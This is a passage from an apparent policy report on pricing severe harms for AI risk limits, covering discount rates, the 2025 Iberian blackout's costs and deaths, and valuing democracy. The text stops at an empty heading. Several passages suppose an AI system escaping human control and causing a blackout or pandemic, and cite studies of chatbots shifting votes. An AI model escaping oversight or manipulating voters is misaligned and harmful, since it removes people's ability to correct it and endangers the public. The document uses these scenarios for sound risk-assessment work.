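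*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent Treasury-commissioned study, recommends making the assumption explicit by discounting everything at one rate, initially 3 percent, and letting the price of health rise over time. It makes an exception for what it calls social insurance, starting at 1.5 percent, for projects that bring the most benefit when society is doing badly, such as preparation for pandemics or defences against the largest terrorist attacks. Safeguards against an AI catastrophe seem to fit that description. Preventing a $1 billion loss 50 years from now is worth $251 million today at the proposed standard rates and $524 million at the insurance rates.

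Freeman and Groom also show how the Treasury arrives at its 3.5 percent discount rate: 0.5 percentage points for impatience, 2 for rising incomes and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. Including catastrophe risk is reasonable for a bridge, which may be useless after a catastrophe. It works badly for setting limits on catastrophic risk itself, because a more dangerous world raises the discount rate and makes future harm count for less. For the largest and longest projects, Freeman and Groom advise against relying on any standard schedule of rates and recommend a separate analysis of people's welfare.

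### Should anyone price these harms?

The best argument for converting harms into money is that safeguards cost money. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and prevents two expected deaths and $15 million of fraud. At $14.2 million per death, the benefit is $43.4 million, so the safeguard is worth having. A company that rejects it because of the cost has in effect valued each death at less than $12.5 million, whether or not it wrote down a figure. Writing the figure down lets other people see that judgment and object to it. HM Treasury similarly says that leaving fatality risks unvalued would effectively treat human safety as worth nothing.

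Measuring harms in money also helps when nobody can price them well. The $150 billion threshold for whether System A or System B was worse is what HM Treasury calls a switching value, the level at which an unknown quantity would change the decision. Analysts can then discuss whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. It is harder to say whether a subverted election can have a defensible price at all.

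The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known case against this approach in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) and a later book. They argue that people who use the value of a statistical life confuse a risk of death with death itself. People may accept small risks for small sums, but when millions face such a risk, some of them die, and those people never agreed to die for that sum. Defenders reply that nobody knows who will die when a government chooses a safety rule, so the choice is about risks. This is a good answer for a road barrier that taxpayers both fund and benefit from. It is much weaker when a company imposes the risk on strangers, because they don't receive the extra $520 a year that a worker in a dangerous job does.

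Ackerman and Heinzerling also object that discounting makes deaths in the distant future look trivial and that adding up dollars ignores who gets hurt. Both complaints are fair, but an assessor can largely address them by using lower discount rates, valuing all deaths equally and setting separate limits on each person's risk. A regulator can also measure harm in dollars without making dollars the decision rule, by setting a ceiling on harm that applies regardless of profit.

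Their most practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that analysts can usually estimate what a rule will cost industry but can put a price on only some of the harm it prevents. Harm without a price tends to be left out of the comparison. A recent American decision is an example.

### The EPA's change in 2026

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two pollutants, ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines, says that earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". EPA particularly objects to its own shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average value, because the damage depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. It says it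 will resume valuing these benefits in dollars once it has enough confidence in the modelling.

The same document still gives costs in dollars, estimating that the turbine rule will save industry between $33.8 million and $87 million over eight years at a 3 percent discount rate. It gives the change in nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, only in tons (41 to 88 more in 2027, and 15 to 296 less in 2032), and describes the health effects in words. This rule is small, and its health effects probably are too, but the practice extends to much larger rules. Irfan, a journalist, reports that EPA had valued the health benefits of its 2024 standard for fine particles at up to $46 billion by 2032, far more than the cost of complying.

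An EPA spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that not monetizing a health effect does not mean ignoring it. That is true in principle, and several of the agency's technical doubts are reasonable. But W. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the American system for pricing risks to life, told Carrier Management (2026) that the change would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations" and described it as valuing expected lives saved at zero. Anyone who compares only the dollar figures is in effect using that value, and Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments* reports that the turbine rule contains no analysis of health benefits to consider alongside those figures.

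Uncertainty is a reason to publish a range. If a safeguard costs $40 million and its benefits lie between $50 million and $500 million, the decision is easy even though the estimate is poor. Researchers outside the agency still put a dollar value on the harm. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the cost of the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

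## How is the loss of critical infrastructure measured?

When power, water, payments or communications fail, most of the harm comes from disruption to the things that depend on them. The electricity a household uses in an hour costs well under a euro, but without it the fridge warms up, the lift stops and a home ventilator may fail.

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33, affected people far from the grid. Data centres switched to backup power, but traffic at four major internet exchange points fell by 33 to 70 percent, and the disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola, according to Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*. Spain's payment systems kept working, but some shops had no power for their card terminals. Online spending fell even in parts of Spain that kept their electricity, probably because the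 servers were on the mainland.

Assessors measure such an event in people and hours, in what users would pay to avoid it, or in the output that industries lose.

### People multiplied by hours

The simplest measure is the number of people who lose a service multiplied by how long they go without it. A million people without water for two days lose two million person-days of service. This works for any service and requires no prices.

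Multiplying the number of people affected by the hours they lost requires care with both numbers. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) estimates that the blackout affected 47 million people, while PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* puts the figure at 60 million. The grid took 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain, but many people got their power back sooner. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had it by about 17:00. By 22:55 operators had restored 55 percent of Spain's supply, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services, and by 04:00 they had restored 87 percent of demand. If supply returned steadily between those times, the average user in Spain went without power for about ten hours. Counting 16 hours for every user would overstate the loss by more than half.

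The affected regions have about 55 million people, so the blackout caused roughly 550 million person-hours without power, or 23 million person-days. For comparison, *Strengthening EU Security of Supply* (2025), by the EU's energy regulators' agency ACER, reports an average disconnection time across the EU of 1 hour 45 minutes in all of 2024.

Person-hours don't measure how much each person needed the service. An hour without power counts the same for someone on a ventilator as for someone with a charged laptop. Unless the assessor adds weights, an hour without water also counts the same as an hour without card payments.

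### The value of lost load

Electricity regulators measure lost supply by the value of lost load, which is the most customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity. BOE's *Resolución de 7 de julio de 2025* (2025), a notice in Spain's official gazette, sets it at €22,879 per megawatt-hour (as corrected five days after publication), roughly a hundred times what a household pays for the same electricity.

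Spain uses this value to set a tolerance limit of 1.5 hours a year on the expected time in which supply can't meet demand. In simplified form, an extra megawatt of capacity that prevents 1.5 hours of shortage a year saves customers about €34,000, so it isn't worth building if it costs more than that a year. The limit covers only shortages of supply. It does not address poor voltage control or generators disconnecting, two of the factors that combined to cause the April blackout, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

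There seems to be no official figure for the electricity that Spain went without, but a rough estimate is possible. Red Eléctrica (2025), the grid operator, reported that demand on 28 April was 40.9 percent lower than on the equivalent day in 2024. An average day in April 2024 used about 640 gigawatt-hours, so the shortfall was around 260 gigawatt-hours. Digital Substation reported that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load, which over ten hours gives a similar total. At €22,879 per megawatt-hour, the loss comes to about €6 billion, excluding the hours after midnight.

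A single value of lost load averages over very different users, and customers can mostly judge only their own losses. A shop may know what it would pay to keep its tills running, but not what its suppliers lose when it closes. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. ACER (2024) reported that EU countries apply the required method inconsistently, particularly when they estimate the value of lost load.

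### Tracing lost output between industries

Input–output models start from a table of what each industry buys from the others. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic Impacts* (2025) applies them to outages such as the Texas blackout of 2021. The study estimates the electricity lost, converts that loss into a percentage fall in what final customers buy, and calculates how much less each industry produces as a result.

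Suppose an outage makes consumers buy €100 million less, and every industry spends 40 cents on supplies for each euro of output. Suppliers lose €40 million of sales, their own suppliers lose €16 million, and so on, for a total of €167 million in lost output. National income falls by only €100 million, because 40 percent of that output consists of supplies whose value is already in the price of other goods. Reporting €167 million as the cost therefore counts the supplies twice.

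These models usually assume that firms can't switch suppliers, draw on inventory or catch up later, which overstates losses. The version above also traces losses only back to suppliers, so it leaves out factories that stop because a part never arrives. None of these models counts personal losses, such as the time passengers spend stuck on a stranded train.

A study can report several measures for one event. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* gives the share of the British population without power, the jobs disrupted and the effect on GDP. It derives the GDP effect by treating people without power as households that spend less.

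### How many people died?

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) cites eight reported deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four had causes such as carbon monoxide from generators and fires started by candles.

Reported deaths miss people who died because, for example, care arrived late. Konstantinoudis and Riou therefore used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. On the day of the blackout and the two days after, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted, with a 95 percent interval from 28 to 300. Portugal had no clear excess. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025), an earlier study of Spain, found 147 extra deaths, but its interval ran from −35 to 330, and several comparable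 excesses had occurred in previous years without a blackout.

Over the full week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain falls to 72, and the true number could easily be zero. One explanation is that very frail people died a few days early. About 100 of the 167 extra deaths were among people aged 85 or over. If each of the 167 people lost four days, the total loss is less than two years of life. If each lost eight years, it is about 1,300 years. The loss in DALYs is therefore far more uncertain than the death toll.

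### Why the cost estimates differ

Published estimates of the blackout's cost to Spain vary from about €200 million to €4.5 billion, mainly because they count different things. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used the bank's data on card payments and cash withdrawals. Household spending fell by 34 percent on the day, but people made up more than half of that over the next two days, leaving a net loss of 15 percent of a normal Monday's spending. The bank converted this to a loss of less than €400 million of GDP by assuming that investment, exports and government spending were unaffected.

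That assumption leaves out factories. Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) reports the government's first estimate, an upper limit of €800 million, half from lost consumer spending and half from lost industrial production and spoiled stock. In La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2025), the transcript of a government press conference, the economy minister said that card purchases had fallen by about 55 percent but were already recovering. The European Conservative's *Spain’s Government Downplays Blackout’s True Economic Impact* reports that the ministry later put the total at around €200 million. The magazine disputes that figure, citing companies' reported losses.

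The day after the blackout, CEOE, Spain's main business lobby, estimated the loss at €1.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the minister, such estimates took each sector's daily contribution to GDP and assumed how badly the blackout had affected it. The investment bank RBC gave a range of €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion (cited by EPRINC, 2026). El País' *¿Cuánto le costará a España el apagón masivo?* (2025) points out that the top of that range is roughly what Spain produces in a day. To lose that much, the country would have had to produce nothing all day and make up none of it afterwards, but the power was on until 12:33.

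An estimate of lost output between CaixaBank's and CEOE's looks most credible, because CaixaBank ignored industry and CEOE made its estimate before much of the recovery. The €6 billion value of lost load is higher than all the output estimates, partly because it includes losses outside GDP. For example, someone who shops on Tuesday instead of Monday barely changes GDP, but might have paid to avoid the inconvenience.

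### How the blackout ranks

The table compares the blackout with two invented events: a derailment that kills 50 people and does €20 million of damage, and a fraud that costs €2 billion.

| Measure | Blackout | Derailment | Fraud | Worst event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 8 | 50 | 0 | Derailment |
| Extra deaths, Spain, three days | 167 | 50 | 0 | Blackout |
| Person-hours without power | 550 million | 0 | 0 | Blackout |
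| Money, government's upper limit | €0.8 billion | €0.02 billion | €2 billion | Fraud |
| Money, top of RBC's range | €4.5 billion | €0.02 billion | €2 billion | Blackout |

The blackout's rank depends on both the unit and the estimate the assessor chooses within that unit. A regulator who specifies that S is measured in deaths or euros also has to specify how to count them. The blackout ranks far ahead in person-hours, but that unit can't be used to rank the derailment against the fraud.

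### Why the cost per hour changes

A fixed price per hour assumes that every hour without power is equally bad. In industry, the first moments can be among the most expensive, because machines stop mid-process. CEOE said that the blackout had damaged some industrial ovens and that refineries might need a week or more to resume fully. Much of that cost would probably have been the same whether the blackout lasted one hour or ten.

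The next few hours of an outage tend to cost less, because people can rely on batteries, generators and fridges that are still cold. Costs then rise as these reserves run out. Shreedhar and colleagues note that the industry standard requires a data centre to store 12 hours of fuel. A Spanish centre with only that much fuel and no deliveries would therefore have gone offline four hours before the grid returned. A second day without power could have cost far more than the first.

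Prices from short outages are therefore a poor guide to long ones. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a calculator for the cost of local outages of up to 24 hours. The version that Berkeley Lab (2026) describes is based on customer surveys covering 30 American service territories. The laboratory has a separate tool for longer outages, according to T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* (2025).

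Longer outages also give failures more time to spread. Interdependence models represent this spread with coefficients for how much each service relies on the others. If a city loses 40 percent of its power, and each percent of lost power removes half a percent of its water supply, water falls by 20 percent. If hospitals lose 0.3 percent of their capacity for each percent of lost power and 0.4 percent for each percent of lost water, they lose 12 percent directly from the power loss and another 8 percent through the water supply, so an assessor who counted only the direct effect would miss two fifths of the total.

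Real services rarely fail in such smooth proportions. A hospital with a generator may lose almost no capacity until the fuel runs out, and then lose most of it within minutes. A model with fixed coefficients would overstate the harm at first and understate it later.

### Counting each loss once

Adding the €6 billion value of lost load to the €800 million of lost output and stock would count many losses twice. A factory would pay to avoid a power cut because it expects to lose output and stock. Some people's answers may also include the danger to their own lives, so adding a value for deaths can count part of that loss twice.

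A workable rule is to price either the outage or its consequences, but not both. Pricing the consequences is usually better for a tolerance limit, because it shows deaths separately and works for services other than electricity. For the blackout, an assessor could add deaths, at the American value of a statistical life of about €12.5 million each, to the €800 million for output and stock. The total is €0.9 billion with the eight reported deaths or €2.9 billion with the 167 extra deaths in Spain.

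Assessors can report person-hours next to that total without pricing them. To include inconvenience in the total, they can set a price per person-hour, much as the Swiss government prices supply disruption, as long as the price excludes deaths and lost output. At €1 per person-hour, a ten-hour blackout for 45 million people would add €450 million.

### American thresholds and AI models

*The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), by the US Department of Homeland Security, used separate thresholds for deaths and economic losses to decide which events were of national importance. It included earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires if they caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. A cyberattack on data had to cause at least $1 billion in losses, while one with physical effects had to cause one death or $100 million in losses. The department said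 it did not treat these thresholds as equivalent or assign dollar values to deaths.

It reported deaths, injuries and illnesses, economic costs, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage separately, because a single metric was judged infeasible. It had no separate category for loss of service. Electric grid failure was not on the list of events, although participants suggested adding it to later versions. A blackout like Spain's would have qualified if a cyberattack had caused it, but not if the cause was a technical failure of the grid.

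Recent models of AI harm, including Anterola and colleagues' model, mostly measure cyber risks in dollars again. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also use economic impact to compare 12 scenarios of lost control over AI, two of which involve disruption of critical infrastructure. They adjust the $1 billion threshold for attacks on data to $1.4 billion for inflation, and class smaller events as "deviations" that are relatively easy to contain. They acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy.

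If an AI system outside human control caused a blackout like Spain's, the blackout would be classed as a deviation using the government's cost estimate of €800 million (about $0.9 billion), and one class higher using CEOE's estimate of €1.6 billion ($1.8 billion). The number of people who died or lost power would affect the classification only if the cost estimate accounted for those harms.

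## Can damage to democratic institutions and public trust be priced?

Comparing the two hypothetical AI systems still requires V, the dollar value of avoiding one subverted national election. System A is worse than System B only if V is above $150 billion, and A exceeds the $100 million limit on expected yearly harm only if V is above $30 billion. No market sets a price for an election, so economists have to estimate V indirectly.

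Some economists measure how much national income a country loses when its democracy breaks down. Others ask how much income citizens would want in exchange for giving up free elections, and the answers can reflect anything they care about. Self-government may also have value that depends neither on its effect on income nor on what citizens would accept to give it up. The Atlantic Council's *Dimensions of freedom and economic performance* separates this intrinsic value, which people can defend on ethical grounds, from the question of whether democracy makes a country richer.

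### What democracy indices measure

Before pricing a decline in democracy, an assessor needs to know how large it is. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks country experts to rate features such as the fairness of elections, press freedom and the independence of courts. A statistical model adjusts for experts who rate more harshly than others. V-Dem combines the adjusted ratings into five main indices, for electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. Each runs from 0 to 1. Researchers sometimes average all five, as in *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024), which compares growth in Benin and Togo.

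According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the world has lost the democratic gains made since 1978. The size of such a decline depends on whether the assessor counts countries or people. By V-Dem figures quoted in the International Liberty Institute's *Democracy Erosion Study* (2026), 87 of 179 countries are democracies, but only 26 percent of the world's people live in them.

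The indices don't measure how much harm a decline does. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 may do less harm than a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and converting either into deaths or dollars requires further evidence.

### Lost income

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known estimate of democracy's effect on income. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Its model predicts a country's income per head from whether it is a democracy, its income in the previous four years, and fixed effects for each country and year. The model includes past income because dictatorships often fall during a recession, and in a simple before-and-after comparison the slump would look like an effect of democracy.

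In their preferred version, democracy raises income by 0.787 percent in the first year, and about 96.3 percent of any gain carries over to the next year. The long-run gain is therefore 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent. After 25 years the gain is 17 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 27. The gain comes slowly, and Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer than nondemocracies after five or six years.

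Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, used the same data but let the effect differ between countries, and found an average gain of about 10 percent at most. He also tested how much the original result relied on a few observations. One of Acemoglu and colleagues' main checks, which uses waves of democratisation in the surrounding region to isolate democracy's effect, lost statistical significance when he dropped between 3 and 7 percent of the data. The Atlantic Council's *2025 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2025) puts the gain at 8.8 percent over 20 years.

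These figures describe what countries gain by becoming democracies, but a risk assessor wants to know what they lose when democracy fails. The two need not be equal, since a country that stops holding free elections may keep the schools and roads it built as a democracy. *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025) compares countries where democracy collapsed between 1999 and 2023 with countries that stayed democratic. Income per head fell by about 1.5 percent on average, and by 4 to 6 percent after two decades. Most of the loss came from the collapse of free and fair elections, while weaker courts or a less free press made little measurable difference.

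These smaller numbers are the better starting point for V, but they are fragile too. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt used a cut-off on V-Dem's scale to decide when a democracy had collapsed. With the cut-off at the average score on the electoral index, the estimated loss was 1.6 percent. Lowering the cut-off by an eighth of a standard deviation reduced the estimate to 0.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant.

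Measuring harm by lost income can also give perverse results. Campos (2026) found in *The Political U* that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, have incomes about 20 percent lower than either democracies or autocracies. If lost income were the only harm counted, a democracy that had eroded into a hybrid regime would appear to gain by becoming a full autocracy.

The evidence on trust is older and weaker. In 1997 the economists Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies and found that annual growth was 0.8 percentage points higher for each additional 10 percentage points of the population who said that most people can be trusted. If the relationship is causal, a 10-point fall in trust would leave a country about 18 percent poorer after 25 years than it otherwise would have been, as large a loss as Acemoglu and colleagues' figure for losing democracy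 altogether. That seems far too large. Prosperity and honest courts probably make people more trusting, so the correlation must partly reflect their effect on trust. The survey question is also about trust in other people rather than in institutions, and someone can trust their neighbours while believing that the last election was rigged.

### A rough price for one subverted election

Suppose a country has 50 million adults and a national income of $3 trillion a year. If its democracy breaks down, the loss of income grows steadily from zero to 5 percent in year 25, in line with Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt's estimate for two decades. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the losses add up to $1.2 trillion. If one subverted election in ten ends a democracy, V is $120 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

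| Change to the assumptions | V |
|---|---|
| None | $120 billion |
| Loss reaches 17 percent in year 25 | $408 billion |
| Loss is a constant 1.5 percent from the first year | $78 billion |
| Discount rate is 1.5 percent | $152 billion |
| Democracy and income recover fully after 10 years | $27 billion |
| Half of subverted elections end democracy | $600 billion |
| One in 100 subverted elections ends democracy | $12 billion |

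With the original assumptions, System A's 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a subverted election adds $120 million to its expected cost, bringing the total to $190 million. System B's total is $217 million, so B is worse. Halving the discount rate would make A worse, but only by about $2 million. The calculation leaves out economic growth, and adding growth of 1.5 percent a year would have nearly the same effect as halving the discount rate.

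If democracy recovers after 10 years, V is so low that System A stays within the $100 million limit. Recovery is a realistic possibility. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein, 2026) used data on 202 countries since 1900 and concluded that democratic backsliding often reverses instead of ending in lasting autocracy.

Changing several assumptions together changes V much more. V is about $2.6 trillion if the loss reaches 17 percent, the discount rate is 1.5 percent and half of subverted elections end democracy. It is under $3 billion if democracy recovers after 10 years and only one subverted election in 100 ends it. This almost thousandfold range is too wide to show which system is worse. The calculation does show that the most important unknown is how often a subverted election leads to lasting breakdown, which political scientists can study without pricing the harm.

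### Can AI change an election?

The 1 in 1,000 chance is also invented, and we can't estimate the real one from current research. The closest evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, one arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

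The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters may never do. If 5 percent of voters had such a conversation and 4 percent of those switched sides, 0.2 percent of votes would move, which would change only a very close result. The line between persuasion and subversion is also unclear. Voters who change sides after hearing accurate arguments are doing what voters in a democracy are supposed to do. An assessor would need to count only votes that moved because of false claims or concealed manipulation, but a shift on a 100-point scale doesn't show what caused it.

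### What would citizens give up?

Lost income leaves out whatever people value in democracy besides prosperity. To include that value, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, picked one society from each pair and rated both. The societies varied at random in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health care, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, and whether citizens chose the government through free elections.

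The price of free elections is their effect on the ratings divided by the effect of income. It came to 168 percent of average income in Brazil, 236 percent in France and 219 percent in the United States. An American on an average income would therefore need roughly three times that income to be equally content without free elections.

None of the respondents saw an offer like that. The incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so the price is extrapolated from much smaller differences, on the assumption that people respond to income proportionally. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) repeated the experiment in eight countries, with incomes of up to 2.8 times the average and personal safety as an added feature. The American price fell to about 100 percent of average income when measured by ratings, and the median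 was 119 percent when measured by choices. Respondents may have focused less on elections because income varied more and safety also mattered. Measured by choices, the median price was 170 percent in Argentina and only 27 percent in urban China.

In the invented country, average income is $60,000 per adult. Suppose one subverted election in ten deprives the country of one year of free elections. V is then $657 billion at the American price from 2023, $300 billion at 100 percent of average income, and $81 billion at the Chinese price. System A is worse at the first two values, and System B is worse at the third. A year without elections would be valued at the country's whole national income at the second price and more than twice that at the first. Values this high are possible only because they are the compensation people would demand, not money they could pay.

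An average price also doesn't show how many people would accept it. Adserà and colleagues simulated a vote in their 2023 study and found that a majority preferred the society without elections only if everyone's income rose by about 400 percent in Brazil and France and 500 percent in the United States.

People seem much less attached to democracy when they choose between politicians. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, had Americans choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as undermining the free press or fair elections. Candidates with such a position lost 11.7 percent of their vote share, and only 3.5 percent in match-ups that resembled real elections. Only 13.1 percent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position when that meant voting for the other party. Respondents punished candidates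 more severely for extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The day before a 2017 congressional election in Montana, a candidate assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on the day. They found that only politically moderate precincts turned against the candidate.

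The two sets of results are compatible, because Adserà and colleagues asked about losing free elections altogether and Graham and Svolik asked about single violations. But they make it risky to price a decline step by step. If a government dismantles democracy in 20 small steps, voters may put a low price on each one, and the 20 prices could add up to far less than the price they would put on losing democracy altogether. It is safer to price the loss of democracy and multiply that price by how much each step raises the chance of the loss.

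### Problems with asking the public

Economists also use stated preference surveys to value public goods that nobody buys, such as clean air and wild places. As with small risks of death, people often offer about the same amount for very different quantities. In a study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

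The same habit would make a survey on election security nearly useless for finding V. Suppose each of the 50 million adults would pay $3 a year to reduce the chance of a subverted election from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is the difference between Systems A and B. Together they would pay $150 million for a reduction of 0.0009, so V would be $167 billion. If they would also pay $3 for a reduction of 0.0001, V would be $1.5 trillion. Neither figure means anything if respondents just think that fair elections deserve a few dollars.

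Protest answers cause a different problem. Some people refuse to name a price because they think the government should already protect elections, or that elections should not be for sale (psychologists call trading such values for money a taboo trade-off). If 70 people would each pay $100 and 30 refuse to answer, the average is $100 if the analyst leaves out the refusals and $70 if the analyst counts them as zero. If people are instead asked what compensation they would accept for the damage, and those 30 would accept no sum, there is no finite average.

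Asking people to choose between imaginary societies avoids open refusals but doesn't solve the underlying problem. A respondent who would never give up free elections picks the democratic society every time, but the statistical model combines those choices with everyone else's and still produces a finite price.

The most influential defence of these surveys came from a panel that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. A survey for the state of Alaska had estimated the loss to the American public at $2.8 billion, most of it to people who would never visit the coast. In 1993 the panel, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, concluded that a good survey could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages.

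The panel set demanding conditions. Researchers should interview people in person, ask what they would pay rather than what they would accept in compensation, and frame the question as a vote on a specific programme with a stated cost. They should also remind respondents of other uses for the money, let them decline to answer, and show that people offer more for a larger benefit. The surveys by Adserà and colleagues took place online, measured compensation and offered elections only as all or nothing. As studies of political attitudes, they didn't need to meet the panel's conditions, but a regulator shouldn't use their prices as damages.

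There is also some evidence that people can weigh very different goods coherently. *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy*, an AlphaGalileo press release, describes a 2025 survey in which 896 Americans traded off aspects of life such as health, income, dignity and democratic norms. The researchers found consistent patterns in the answers. A common metric requires such consistency, but consistent answers about everyday wellbeing don't show that people can price a small change in the risk to an election.

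### Citizens and consumers

Even a perfect survey of people's willingness to pay might measure the wrong thing. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that people's preferences as consumers are separate from their judgments as citizens. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in a wild valley in California. Many would have liked to ski there, but nearly all thought the government would be wrong to allow it. A survey of what they would pay for lift tickets would have measured their wish to ski but not their judgment about whether the resort should be built.

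On this view, asking what someone would pay to keep elections fair treats a belief as a desire. A belief can be mistaken, and people support it with reasons. A court wouldn't decide a murder trial by asking how much each juror would pay for a conviction. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), added that people value different goods in different ways. They value consumer goods by buying them for their own use, but they share political goods with other citizens and have to decide about them by discussion and voting.

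Pricing democracy also gives more weight to the rich, as pricing safety does. In Adserà and colleagues' 2026 results, elections affected people's judgments equally whether their imaginary income was high or low. Yet in most countries, people with low imaginary incomes would have given up elections for an extra 20 to 50 percent of average income, while people with high ones wanted 50 to 100 percent. The difference arose because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty. A regulator who added up the dollars would count the same commitment to democracy about twice as heavily when a richer person held it.

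Defenders of pricing can reply that democratic safeguards also cost money, so a parliament that funds paper ballots and audits has to limit what it spends on them. In the NOAA panel's survey format, people also answer as voters, because they say whether they would support a programme that raises everyone's taxes.

That reply works for spending on safeguards but, as with risks to life, is much weaker when a company imposes the risk on other people. Sagoff and Anderson's argument is therefore stronger for a tolerance limit than for a budget, and it supports having a legislature decide how much risk to allow.

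### Slow erosion

Public trust and democratic norms can decline for years without any single event severe enough to reach S, whereas a subverted election happens on a known date. Swiss officials sort losses of public confidence into severity classes, but their method also needs an event to classify.

Slow erosion may not reduce average income either. *The Economic Consequences of Democratic Backsliding*, by Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, examines American states where democratic institutions weakened between 2000 and 2023, for example through gerrymandering and voting restrictions. The researchers looked for sustained declines in an index of state democracy and ignored short-term fluctuations (*Economic consequences of democratic backsliding*, 2025). Income per head did not systematically fall, but inequality and poverty rose. An assessor who priced the damage from average income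 alone would have put it at about zero.

A regulator could instead limit how far an index falls over several years, but would then have to decide how much of the fall to attribute to AI. Chong and Gradstein found that political polarisation tends to rise before democracies collapse, and AI-generated disinformation may do most of its harm where people are already polarised. Suppose polarisation alone would lower a country's index by 0.03, disinformation alone by 0.01, and both together by 0.10. Removing the disinformation would prevent 0.07 of the fall and removing the polarisation would prevent 0.09, which add up to 0.16, more than the whole fall.

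The relevant figure for a limit on AI is 0.07, because the country would avoid that much damage without the disinformation. This figure is much harder to apply to one company. If ten developers offer equally capable systems, removing any one of them might prevent almost nothing, since propagandists would switch to another. Each developer could then pass a limit on its own contribution while the index fell by the full 0.10.

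## Where does loss of human control fall on a severity scale?

Lists of severe AI harms usually put loss of control next to deaths and economic damage, although it can cause both. An AI system that nobody can stop might release a pathogen or empty bank accounts. An assessor who scores loss of control by those results and also scores the results separately counts the same harm twice.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of escaping control, and an escape has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. That makes 100 expected deaths a year. Terrorists who misuse the same system add another 50. An assessor who enters 100 deaths under "loss of control" and 150 under "pandemics" counts the 100 deaths from escape twice and gets a total of 250 instead of 150.

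The simplest way to avoid counting deaths twice is to count them under pandemics and score loss of control only for whatever harm remains. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control of an AI system from control of what people care about, such as a reliable food supply. It defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A company that spends an afternoon unable to stop its AI trading software has lost control of an AI system, but everyone involved can still set and pursue goals. After counting the deaths and damage, an assessor still has to score the further harm that an uncontrolled system could still do and people's loss of the power to decide their own future.

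### Two definitions

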